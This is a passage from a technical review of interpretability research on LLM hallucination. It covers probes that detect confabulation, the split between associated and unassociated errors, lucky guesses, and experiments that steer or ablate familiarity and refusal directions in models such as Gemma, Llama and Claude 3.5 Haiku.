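### What the probes detected

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, and tested them on 200 of each. The probes used information from the prompt, available before the model wrote its answer. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

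| Predictor | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity (page views) | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

On Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones.

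A single score for all errors would hide most of this difference. Weighting LLaMA's two last-token scores by how common each kind of error was gives

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89

This looks like a good detector, although it performs poorly on the errors people would often encounter when asking about well-known subjects. The calculation also favors the detector, because it uses a separate probe for each kind of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained on a mixture of both kinds, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

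Unassociated errors are easier to detect, apparently because their hidden states resemble one another. When the model has stored little about a person, little information specific to that person reaches the end of the prompt, so the states for different people stay similar. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the average cosine similarity between states was about 0.5 for unassociated errors and about 0.2 for both right answers and associated errors. Unassociated errors therefore formed a separate cluster, while associated errors overlapped with right answers.

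Training the model to refuse gave a similar pattern. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse on 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers on 1,000 that it had completed correctly. It then refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, no more than the 29.5% refusal rate on prompts it had previously got right. When trained to refuse on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to such errors.

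### Does this rule out truth?

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. But their sorting rule accounts for part of the result. It counts a wrong answer as associated only if the answer depends on the subject more than right answers do on average. Many right answers must fall below that average, so a wrong answer could depend on the subject as much as they do and still count as unassociated. Because the rule selects associated errors for their resemblance to recall, a probe is bound to have more trouble with them.

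The rule probably also selects confident errors. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one name, blocking the subject can move nearly all of it elsewhere. If it spreads the probability over many common first names, much of that spread may remain after blocking, so the divergence stays low. The score of 0.49 for answer probability may therefore partly result from the sorting. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their attention results follow from how they defined the groups. For independent support, they corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the end of the prompt, and found similar effects on right answers and associated errors. But information about the person also passes through these states, so this support isn't fully independent. Comparing right and wrong answers with equal divergence would be a fairer test.

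The associated errors were a useful control for familiarity, because the people in them were about as well known as the people in the right answers (popularity scored 0.48). The last-token probe scored 0.69 on them (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). This is clearly above chance, and page views can't explain it. It could reflect some information about truth.

The AUROC could also reflect the kind of fact requested. Cheang and colleagues pooled the four relations, and the state at the end of a prompt surely differs between a question about a date and one about a name. Suppose, with invented percentages, that dates made up 60% of the associated errors and 22% of the right answers. A probe that detected only whether the prompt asked for a date would then score 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.22)/2 = 0.69 by the two-group formula. The AUROC therefore needs to be computed within each relation before anyone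 treats it as a truth signal.

The experiment also covers only short completions by two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark's truth directions generalised better in larger models than in a 7-billion-parameter one. Because the probes read the models' states only up to the end of the prompt, the results don't show whether those states reflect the error once a model has written "Chicago".

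### What lucky guesses would show

The results fit about equally well with the idea that these probes detect answers the model had little basis for. That is closer to detecting fabrication than truth, which is more encouraging for anyone who wants to detect confabulation. Most unassociated errors are presumably made up, and the probe detected them with an AUROC of 0.93.

This reading has two weaknesses. Popularity alone scored 0.87 on the same errors, so a probe that detected only familiarity could do nearly as well. The Chicago answer is also a confabulation, so a probe that misses such answers detects fabrication incompletely at best.

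Lucky guesses, which are fabricated but true, can help distinguish between the two interpretations. The table shows the AUROC an ideal probe of each kind would reach in two comparisons. In each comparison, the answer named first is the positive case.

| Comparison, with equally familiar subjects | Correctness probe | Fabrication probe | Familiarity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses against lucky guesses | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
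| Lucky guesses against recalled right answers | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Cheang and colleagues put all right answers in one class, so their scores can't settle this. Their choice of relations also made lucky guesses rare, since people rarely guess a stranger's birth date correctly and a model presumably does no better. If lucky guesses were common, the usual right/wrong labels would lower the score of a good fabrication probe. For example, if a tenth of the right answers were lucky guesses and every wrong answer was also a guess, a perfect fabrication probe would tie on a tenth of the pairs of right and wrong answers and score 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95 for predicting errors.

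Researchers could look for lucky guesses among right answers that hardly change when they block the subject. This would find guesses based only on the question, such as a common first name for someone's father. It would miss guesses based on the sound of a name, such as Astrid Lindgren's, because blocking the name removes its sound along with any stored facts. Replacing her name with an unfamiliar Swedish one would be a better check. Associated errors could also come from the sound of a name. But they made up only 1% of answers about the least popular people, whose names sound like anyone else's, so the sound alone must rarely have been enough to pass the threshold.

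### False correlations planted in training

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied guesses based on names. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained small models on descriptions of 10,000 of them, so they knew which people were in each model's training data.

They also linked surnames to attributes with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise they drew it at random. A surname therefore gives no information about the birth city at ρ = 0 and nearly always determines it at ρ = 0.9.

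To test the detectors, Wang and colleagues asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and 2,000 new people, created by changing only the middle name. They counted answers about the new people as hallucinations. The detectors included a linear probe and several measures of uncertainty. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROCs fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were of little use at 0.9. The models increasingly gave the city that went with the surname. AUROCs fell in the same way when the researchers taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text.

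A simple calculation shows how such a decline can arise. Suppose a detector perfectly recognises an answer about a new person when the surname is no help, but can't distinguish it from an answer about a known person when the surname suggests a city. If the surname is helpful for a share ρ of the new people, then

AUROC = (1 − ρ) + ρ/2 = 1 − ρ/2

At ρ = 0.9 this gives 0.55.

The models had never read about the new people, so these answers are closer to educated guesses than to errors about familiar subjects. At ρ = 0.9, the same guess would be right about nine times in ten for another person added with that surname under the same rule. The experiment therefore tests whether a detector can detect that the model has no stored fact about the person, and it counts against the view that probes reliably detect fabrication.

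This may be only weak evidence against that view. At high ρ, a model can also use surnames to guess the birthplaces of people it has read about, without memorising most of those birthplaces. Its supposedly factual answers would then come from the same guesswork as its hallucinations, and a probe would have no difference in process to detect. A cleaner comparison would use the known people who break the surname rule, because a model can hardly get their birthplaces right unless it has memorised them.

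Wang and colleagues also planted a correlation in the wording of questions during fine-tuning, tying questions about profession to one fixed template with varying strength. Without this link, perplexity separated known from unknown people almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell sharply as the link grew stronger. Most other detectors also got worse. A detector can therefore fail because of question wording that has nothing to do with the person.

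Wang and colleagues also added refusal training, using examples in which the right response to a question about an unknown person was "I don't know." As ρ rose, models refused fewer questions about new unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known ones. Increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't prevent this.

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect confident guesses. In their simplified model, one region of the input space follows a rule that makes the label +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, or the reverse. Elsewhere the label is a coin toss. The best prediction for a new input is the average label, which is ±(0.99 − 0.01) = ±0.98 where the rule applies and 0 where it doesn't. They prove, under technical assumptions, that a broad class of predictors approaches these values even after memorising the training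 data. Where the rule applies, guesses about new inputs will therefore pass a confidence threshold below 0.98. A predictor can avoid this by memorising without generalising, but then it learns nothing useful about new inputs. The proof concerns confidence in the output, so it doesn't show that every hidden-state probe must fail.

For evidence from ordinary training data, Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. They sorted the questions into five groups by how often names and terms in the question share a Wikipedia article with those in the model's answer. All the detectors, including linear probes, did worse as this overlap rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

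One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong answer overlapped much more with "computer scientist" than the right one did (0.0785 against 0.0099), but hardly at all with Adve's name (0.0006). The error probably came from her profession, so blocking attention to her name might not have changed the answer. In that case, Cheang and colleagues' method could have classed the answer as unassociated despite its strong association with her profession.

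### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

None of these experiments checked whether the model had also stored the right answer to the question it got wrong. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers to questions whose right answer the model knew, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked each trivia or search question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt, and treated the answer as known if all six replies were right. Llama gave six right replies for 66.0% of TriviaQA questions and none for 30.6%.

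They then asked the known questions again with different introductions. One told the model to be truthful, another imitated a hesitant user, and a third described a weak student taking a test. Models got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the known questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when told to "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate".

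The introductions may not be the only cause, because the new prompts also had one worked example instead of three. The test for knowledge is also imperfect. Random guessing is unlikely to produce six right answers, but a model that always guesses "Sweden" for a Swedish-sounding name would pass.

Kim and colleagues use a looser test, which counts more guesses as knowledge because it requires only one right answer from many equivalent prompts. Among the questions that models got right under some prompts and wrong under others, the median success rate over 30 prompts was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. Suppose a model hasn't stored the answer and guesses right 5% of the time, independently for each prompt. Its chance of at least one right answer in 30 is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79, so a lucky guess could easily be mistaken for stored knowledge.

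A model can also repeat an error for different reasons. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) sorts errors into wrong knowledge, missing knowledge and distraction by the supplied context, and doesn't treat a stable error alone as evidence of wrong knowledge.

Models can also fail to combine facts that they state correctly one at a time. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asks models to choose between a right and a wrong candidate, and separately asks for the deciding fact about each one. A Claude model answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the items but chose wrongly on 19% of those, which made up 61% of its errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 40% on the remaining items, so knowing both facts helped a great deal.

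### Can probes catch these errors?

Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes to separate right answers from wrong ones on questions whose answers the model had been shown to know. When probes trained with one kind of introduction were tested with the others, their performance fell by less than 5%. They infer that the errors share a mechanism, whatever the introduction. This seems at first to conflict with Cheang and colleagues' finding that probes do poorly when an error resembles recall.

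However, the two studies selected different errors. Simhi and colleagues required the model to have the right answer available, while Cheang and colleagues required the wrong answer to depend strongly on the subject. A model could meet the second requirement by calling Chicago Obama's birthplace, whether or not it had also stored Honolulu. Simhi and colleagues also took the hidden state at the final token of the answer, which may already reflect a conflict between that answer and what the model has stored.

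A probe at that position can also use the answer's wording. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes on generated answers. It also found that rough automatic correctness labels can create an apparent signal that survives transfer tests. Simhi and colleagues labelled answers by exact match with the reference. They checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found that this method had been too strict for only one. A bigger concern is that their right and wrong answers belong to different questions. The questions a model gets wrong after a small change in the prompt may be the ones it knows least well, and a probe could detect those whatever introduction the prompt used.

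*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* supplied the candidate answers itself to remove clues in the wording. In its task, an ant moves around a grid, and each candidate states a final position. A classifier that saw only the candidate scored 0.500, so the wording gave no clue to the correct answer. On short paths, a hidden-state probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference between answers. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. Hidden states can therefore hold some information about truth that the model's preference doesn't reflect, at least when the model can partly work out the answer. The task involves spatial reasoning instead of stored facts, so the result may not extend to facts such as Obama's birthplace.

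Models also give some wrong answers to known questions with high certainty. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first reported such errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. *HACK* found that between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions passed the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. To avoid exaggerating this share, Simhi and colleagues set the threshold where certainty best separated right answers from wrong ones.

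Confident errors also recurred under different prompts more often than randomly chosen errors did. For Llama on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the confident errors from two prompt settings overlapped by 25.7% on average, compared with 5.1% for random sets of errors of the same size. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, while a linear probe did almost equally well on both. The probe must therefore have used something besides the certainty of the output, but that could have been the difficulty of the question or the wording of the answer.

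### When the right answer can still be decoded

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for traces of the right answer inside language models. They asked eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions each from PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity. They then examined the cases where a model didn't rank the first token of the right answer highest.

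Their simplest decoder, the logit lens, takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the final state into scores for the next token. They called the right answer readable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other people's birthplaces for a question about someone's birthplace. They repeated the test with two trained decoders. As a control, they retrained one of them with a randomly chosen candidate answer labelled as right.

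| Decoder | Share of failures with a readable right answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23% to 42% |
| Decoder fitted to predict the final state | 33% to 43% |
| Probe trained on right answers | 27% to 31% |
| The same probe with random labels | 10% to 15% |
| All three real decoders agree | 10% to 16% |

Picking one of nine candidates at random would succeed 11% of the time, close to the control's rate. The real decoders therefore found information about the right answer in a substantial minority of failures, though different decoders often found it in different failures.

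An answer can be readable from a hidden state without being a stored fact. If a person's name sounds French, the hidden state may favour "Paris" over eight birthplaces from around the world even if the model has stored nothing about the person. The random-label control doesn't rule this out, because it tests only whether the choice of candidates and the training procedure could produce the result. A stricter test would use candidates that suit the name equally well.

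Decoding an answer is also different from detecting an error. Ruscio and Thompson had to supply the right answer and its competitors, but a confabulation probe has to evaluate the model's answer without being given the right one. A model's middle layers could contain traces of "Honolulu" even if its states contain no usable sign that "Chicago" is wrong.

Ruscio and Thompson describe the failure as occurring at the output, where the top wrong token scores higher than the right one. In 67% to 82% of failures, that wrong token already had the higher score in the model's average final state for these prompts. Common tokens tend to start with higher scores, but removing the direction associated with token frequency recovered the right first token in only 2% to 5% of failures, so frequency alone doesn't explain them.

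Increasing the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers recovered it in 83% to 92% of failures. This doesn't show that the answer was stored in the model, because the edit uses the right token. Readable failures were no easier to repair. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit recovered 75% of readable failures and 92% of unreadable ones that had started with a similar gap between the two tokens. After the edit, the complete answer was right in only 31% to 38% of all failures, because one correct token often wasn't enough to produce the rest.

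These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. An earlier version normalised the final hidden state twice, which distorted its measurements. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn that version's claim that the models fall into two types, those that lack support for the right answer and those that give too much support to a rival answer.

The clearest evidence that models fail to use facts they have stored comes from questions a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such cases per model. They copied a hidden state from about three quarters of the way through the successful run into the failed one, then let the model finish. This recovered the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the copied state came from a different question. The successful run's state therefore held information specific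 to that answer, which the failed run lacked or had too little of by that stage. The samples are small, and a guess that succeeds in only one format could produce the same pattern.

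## What happens when the direction is changed

Ruscio and Thompson replaced a whole hidden state in a failed run with one from a successful run. Other researchers change the hidden state along a single direction, often the one a probe uses, to test whether that direction affects what the model writes.

### Steering, ablation and their controls

To steer a model, researchers choose a direction d of length 1 and add a multiple of it to the hidden state h while the model works:

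h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. In ablation, they instead subtract whatever the hidden state already has along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Steering can push a hidden state to values that never occur in normal use, so it can show effects that the direction doesn't usually have. Ablation only removes the component along the direction, so if the output changes, the model was probably using that direction. Linear erasure is a similar edit, but the erasure studies described earlier mostly measured its effect on a probe rather than on the model's answers.

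Any large enough change to a model's activations will disturb its output, so researchers also need to test random directions of the same length for comparison. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered models at three strengths along directions that predicted errors on multiple-choice questions. The effect grew steadily with strength for 51.8% of 8,256 pairs of direction and question, but also for 46.6% of pairs with random directions.

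Another control is to ask questions whose answers the intervention shouldn't change. If the aim is to stop a model from describing invented people, it should still describe real ones. Researchers also need to check whether the intervention harms the model's general performance. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering towards refusal lowered a model's scores on general benchmarks. Steering along an unrelated direction for philosophy also lowered them, and under that steering the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

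Steering can damage a model's output in a way that looks like an improvement. O'Neill and colleagues used their probe's direction to steer Gemma 2 2B while it summarised news articles, with 128 summaries at each strength. The strongest steering in one direction gave a hallucination rate of 0.86, and the strongest in the other gave 0.35, but with a repetition rate of 0.84. A model that keeps repeating itself has little opportunity to add false details, so the lower hallucination rate is poor evidence that steering made the summaries more faithful.

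### Directions for known and unknown names

Much of the later work on steering and unfamiliar names goes back to Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?* They found their directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each direction dⱼ has an activation aⱼ(x), which is zero for most inputs, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the sum and the number of active directions. It uses no labels for truth or knowledge, so researchers must work out afterwards what each direction responds to.

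Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then scored each direction by how much more often it was active on unknown entities than on known ones:

separation = share of unknown entities with aⱼ > 0 − share of known entities with aⱼ > 0

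They scored each direction on four types of entity and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. They chose a direction for known entities the same way. A direction that responded only to songs would score low on the other three types, so topic can't explain the result. The best directions came from the middle layers.

The known direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues interpret this as the model detecting whether it can recall facts about an entity. But the known entities were presumably also the more familiar ones, so the labels can't distinguish the ability to recall facts from familiarity.

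Next, they added these directions to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The added vector was about twice as long as a normal hidden state. As a control, they used ten random directions from the same dictionary. On 100 questions about unknown entities, the unknown direction raised refusals to almost 100%, while the known direction reduced them slightly. In one example, the model normally refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer when steered with the known direction. Steering with the unknown direction made it refuse a question about a famous player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

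The ablation is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction. Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The autoencoder was trained on the base model, before Google's chat training, so they suggest that chat training reused an existing signal for unfamiliar names.

Steering also affected the retrieval of facts. Some attention heads carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. Steering with the unknown direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for famous names, and steering with the known direction increased it. Steering towards unfamiliarity may therefore make a model worse at recalling facts as well as more likely to refuse.

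Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for directions that distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the model does answer. In the hidden state just before the answer, they chose the direction whose activation differed most consistently between the two. It reached an AUROC of 0.732 in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. The same direction was active on ordinary sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to respond to missing information in general. This result shows only that the direction predicts errors, and it is subject to the usual confounds, such as how obscure the film or song is.

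Later work has reproduced the detection more reliably than the control. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar direction in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. It separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for an ordinary linear probe, though the difference wasn't statistically clear. Steering with that one direction did nothing useful to refusals. Ablating 200 directions together had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations from that of ablating 200 random ones, which looked like a success until a Claude model graded the answers. Wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and right answers had fallen from 8% to 0%. The intervention beat its random control by causing confabulation. (A model that answers only 8% of questions about "known" entities correctly before any intervention is also an odd starting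 point.)

Brzezinka's Gemma experiment, in which a familiarity direction abolished refusals about obscure and invented athletes, agrees better with the original result.

### When a familiar name suppresses refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how such a signal could act inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They traced circuits, chains of internal features in which one feature raises or lowers the activation of the next. In the circuit for questions about people, the model refuses by default. When it recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features activate and suppress the refusal, and the model answers.

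This suggests how some confabulations arise. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model hasn't stored the fact needed to answer the question. The model then makes up an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues tested their circuits by suppressing and injecting features, so their evidence is more than correlation. But according to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, an online summary of the work, the tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. Other models may not refuse by default. The Bielik models almost never refused, even when asked about a person who didn't exist.

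Where the circuit exists, familiarity causes fabrication as well as confounding probes for it. Strengthening the familiarity signal for Wilson Brown made the model invent an answer, although the question and the model's stored facts stayed the same. Familiarity therefore differs from a confound such as brain size, which can help a classifier predict sex from a scan but doesn't determine a person's sex.

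Familiarity isn't enough by itself, since it also leads to right answers about Michael Jordan. Fabrication requires both that the model answers and that it lacks the fact. As a result, the same familiarity signal can look like an excellent detector or a useless one, depending on when the model refuses. Suppose a model answers 300 questions with these invented results:

| Name | Refusals | Wrong answers | Right answers |
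|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Partly familiar | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Famous | 0 | 10 | 90 |

A probe detects only how unfamiliar the name is. Its AUROC is 0.80 when the researcher drops the refusals and compares wrong answers with right ones. It is exactly 0.50 when refusals are counted with the right answers as negative cases, because the model refuses to discuss the least familiar names. It rises to 0.91 when an instruction to answer in one phrase turns all 90 refusals into invented answers. The probe and its scores for the names are the same in all three cases.

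### Steering away from confabulation

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) tested whether one direction could reduce confabulation on many subjects. They wrote 1,510 prompts in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports, medicine and law. Each category included both real and invented names. They took the hidden state of Llama 3 8B at the last token of each prompt, in layer 14 of 32. To get a direction, they compressed the states, averaged the real and invented groups separately, mapped both averages back to the full space and subtracted one from the other. The compression kept the direction sparse, so that steering would change fewer entries of the hidden state.

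How well the classifier detected confabulation in other categories depended on the category it was trained on. A classifier trained on celebrities was 91.5% to 99% accurate on the other seven, while one trained on medical questions was only 50% to 58% accurate. Ardoin and colleagues used the celebrity direction for all their steering. When asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist, the unsteered model listed headaches and facial pain. Steering it one way along the celebrity direction made it reply that there was no such disorder, and steering it the opposite way made it describe a gradual loss of motor function.

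Stronger pushes away from confabulation reduced it more, and moderate pushes left most answers about real subjects intact. With extreme pushes, the model began to deny knowledge of real subjects too, or wrote incoherent text. Ardoin and colleagues found that their sparse direction caused less incoherence than a plain difference of averages for the same reduction in confabulation. They compared it with directions computed in other ways but not with random directions, so the evidence that the effect is specific comes from its sign and from the answers about real subjects.

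Another language model judged those answers. Its published instructions were to check whether an answer contains information about the subject, not whether the information is true, so the test wasn't strict. The judge matched human labels 95% of the time on that narrower question. Even without steering, Llama claimed that Hangzhou's airport serves over 1.5 million passengers a day, far more than any airport handles. Because the airport is real, a direction built from real and invented names puts this prompt on the side of factual recall, even though the answer is false.

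Ardoin and colleagues argue that their method detects more than whether a name is known. When they trained it on the same names but with questions such as "What is the last letter of Marie Curie?", accuracy on the other categories fell to about 50%. This suggests that the signal at the end of the prompt depends on the question. It doesn't show that the celebrity direction detects fabrication, because the compression keeps only the strongest patterns in the data. With a prompt about letters, the hidden state could still encode familiarity, but too weakly to survive the compression. Accuracy was still 71% with prompts to write the name backwards, a task that also needs no facts about the person.

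### A small change in the error rate

The studies so far mostly counted refusals and fabrications, but *The Confidence Manifold* measured errors on TruthfulQA. It trained a linear probe on supplied right and wrong answers, then added the probe's direction to every token's hidden state at one layer of Qwen2-7B while the model answered 617 held-out questions.

| Push | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Towards "wrong" (α = −5) | 0.61 |
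| None | 0.56 |
| Towards "right" (α = +5) | 0.52 |

The full range is 9.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a random direction and 0.3 for one at right angles to the probe's. The second control adds little to the first, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction is already nearly at right angles to the probe's. Across six models, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

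Much of the 9.1 points comes from making the model worse. Steering improves on the unsteered model by about 4 points, or roughly 25 of the 617 questions. This effect is modest for a direction whose probe had an AUROC of 0.94, though the controls suggest it is real.

The paper reasonably concludes that the direction takes part in producing the output. It is less certain that the direction represents correctness. The right answer to a TruthfulQA question often denies a popular belief, so a direction that only made the model more sceptical could also reduce errors. Testing the direction on questions where the sceptical answer is wrong would distinguish between these explanations. The paper acknowledges that it tested the causal effect only on the kind of data it used for training.

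It also tried to measure how many dimensions the effect needs by swapping part of the hidden state between right and wrong examples. In five models, swapping one to five dimensions worked best. This limits how many dimensions the signal occupies but, as the paper notes, doesn't identify what they represent.

### A perfect detector that steers the wrong way

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a June 2026 study of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, found a much larger gap between detection and control. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated questions about invented entities, such as Norlandia, from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference between the average hidden states of the two groups separated the questions just as well. But adding that difference to the hidden states reduced refusals, so the model fabricated more.

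The study compared this direction with one meant to produce refusals. It built the refusal direction from the model's output weights, by averaging the weights for words such as "cannot" and subtracting the average for words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was −0.06, so they were almost at right angles. A second detection direction, also built from output weights, favoured cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, and between 0.12 and 0.20 across all four models tested. Unrelated directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

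These angles explain less than they seem to. The two directions built from output weights depend on short, hand-picked word lists, and the lists put "It" on opposite sides. The study also found that angles don't predict whether steering will work. In one comparison task, steering always stopped the model from wrapping computer-readable output in formatting marks, even though a detector built from hidden states was again nearly at right angles to the direction that worked. A Llama model with about the same angle as Gemma refused every question about an invented entity without any steering.

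Steering with the second detection direction did reduce fabrication, from about 70% to 40% on 100 questions about invented entities, and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real ones. The study then rotated this direction by 15° towards the refusal direction and tested the result on 115 new questions.

| Questions | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% | 73% |
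| 30 with plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora | 13% | 60% |
| 55 about real subjects | 0% | 2% |

The study presents the rotation as a partial link between detecting and acting, but its validation compared the rotation only with no steering. Over the 60 invented cases, fabrication fell from 73% to 33%, close to the unrotated direction's result on a different set. In the small trial used to choose the angle, the model refused 80% to 90% of 20 questions at every rotation from 0° to 90°, so there is no good evidence that 15° was better than 0°.

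The main result, that one excellent detector pushes the model's behavior in the wrong direction, still stands. The study's explanation is that in the last layers the model is mostly preparing to copy the name from the question. After "What is the capital of Norlandia?", the next token is "Nor" with a probability of about 99%, and removing the detection signal at that stage barely changes this prediction. However, an earlier layer could already have used the signal, and removing it near the end wouldn't show that.

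### Why a detector may fail as a control

Ferrando and colleagues made the same model refuse almost every question by steering with one direction from a sparse autoencoder. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* amplified another such direction, also active on unfamiliar names, by up to 50 times, with no change in refusals. The first direction came from the middle of the network and the second from layer 22 of 26, where little processing remained. Ferrando and colleagues also added a very large fixed amount of their direction, whereas amplification only multiplies the existing activation. The failure to change refusals may therefore depend on the layer and the steering method.

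A direction can also be good at detecting a concept but poor at producing it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives sparse-autoencoder directions two scores. The input score measures how well a direction's activations match the words associated with it, and the output score measures how well those words match the direction's effect on what the model writes. Directions with high output scores steered well, but those with high input scores steered poorly even when they seemed relevant to the concept. A probe chosen for its AUROC is more like a direction chosen for its input score, so it may detect something relevant even if steering with it fails.

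Successful steering is also easy to overinterpret. If a model has stored nothing about Brenda Johnston, steering can't make it retrieve her birthplace, only refuse or guess differently. A fall in fabrication on such questions therefore measures the model's willingness to answer, and a direction that only made "Unfortunately" a more likely first word could produce the same fall. A truth direction should do something that a refusal direction can't, such as changing "Chicago" to "Honolulu" when the model has stored Obama's birthplace but is about to get it wrong. Of the steering results here, only the 4-point improvement on TruthfulQA comes close to this, but greater scepticism could also explain it.

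Timing also limits what steering can do. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied answers that should have relied on supplied documents. One direction in Llama 3.1 8B was consistently active just before the model invented a number, but suppressing it did not stop the model from inventing numbers. Other directions became active only during or after the false words, too late for steering to prevent them. A probe that used those directions could still flag the error to a reader.
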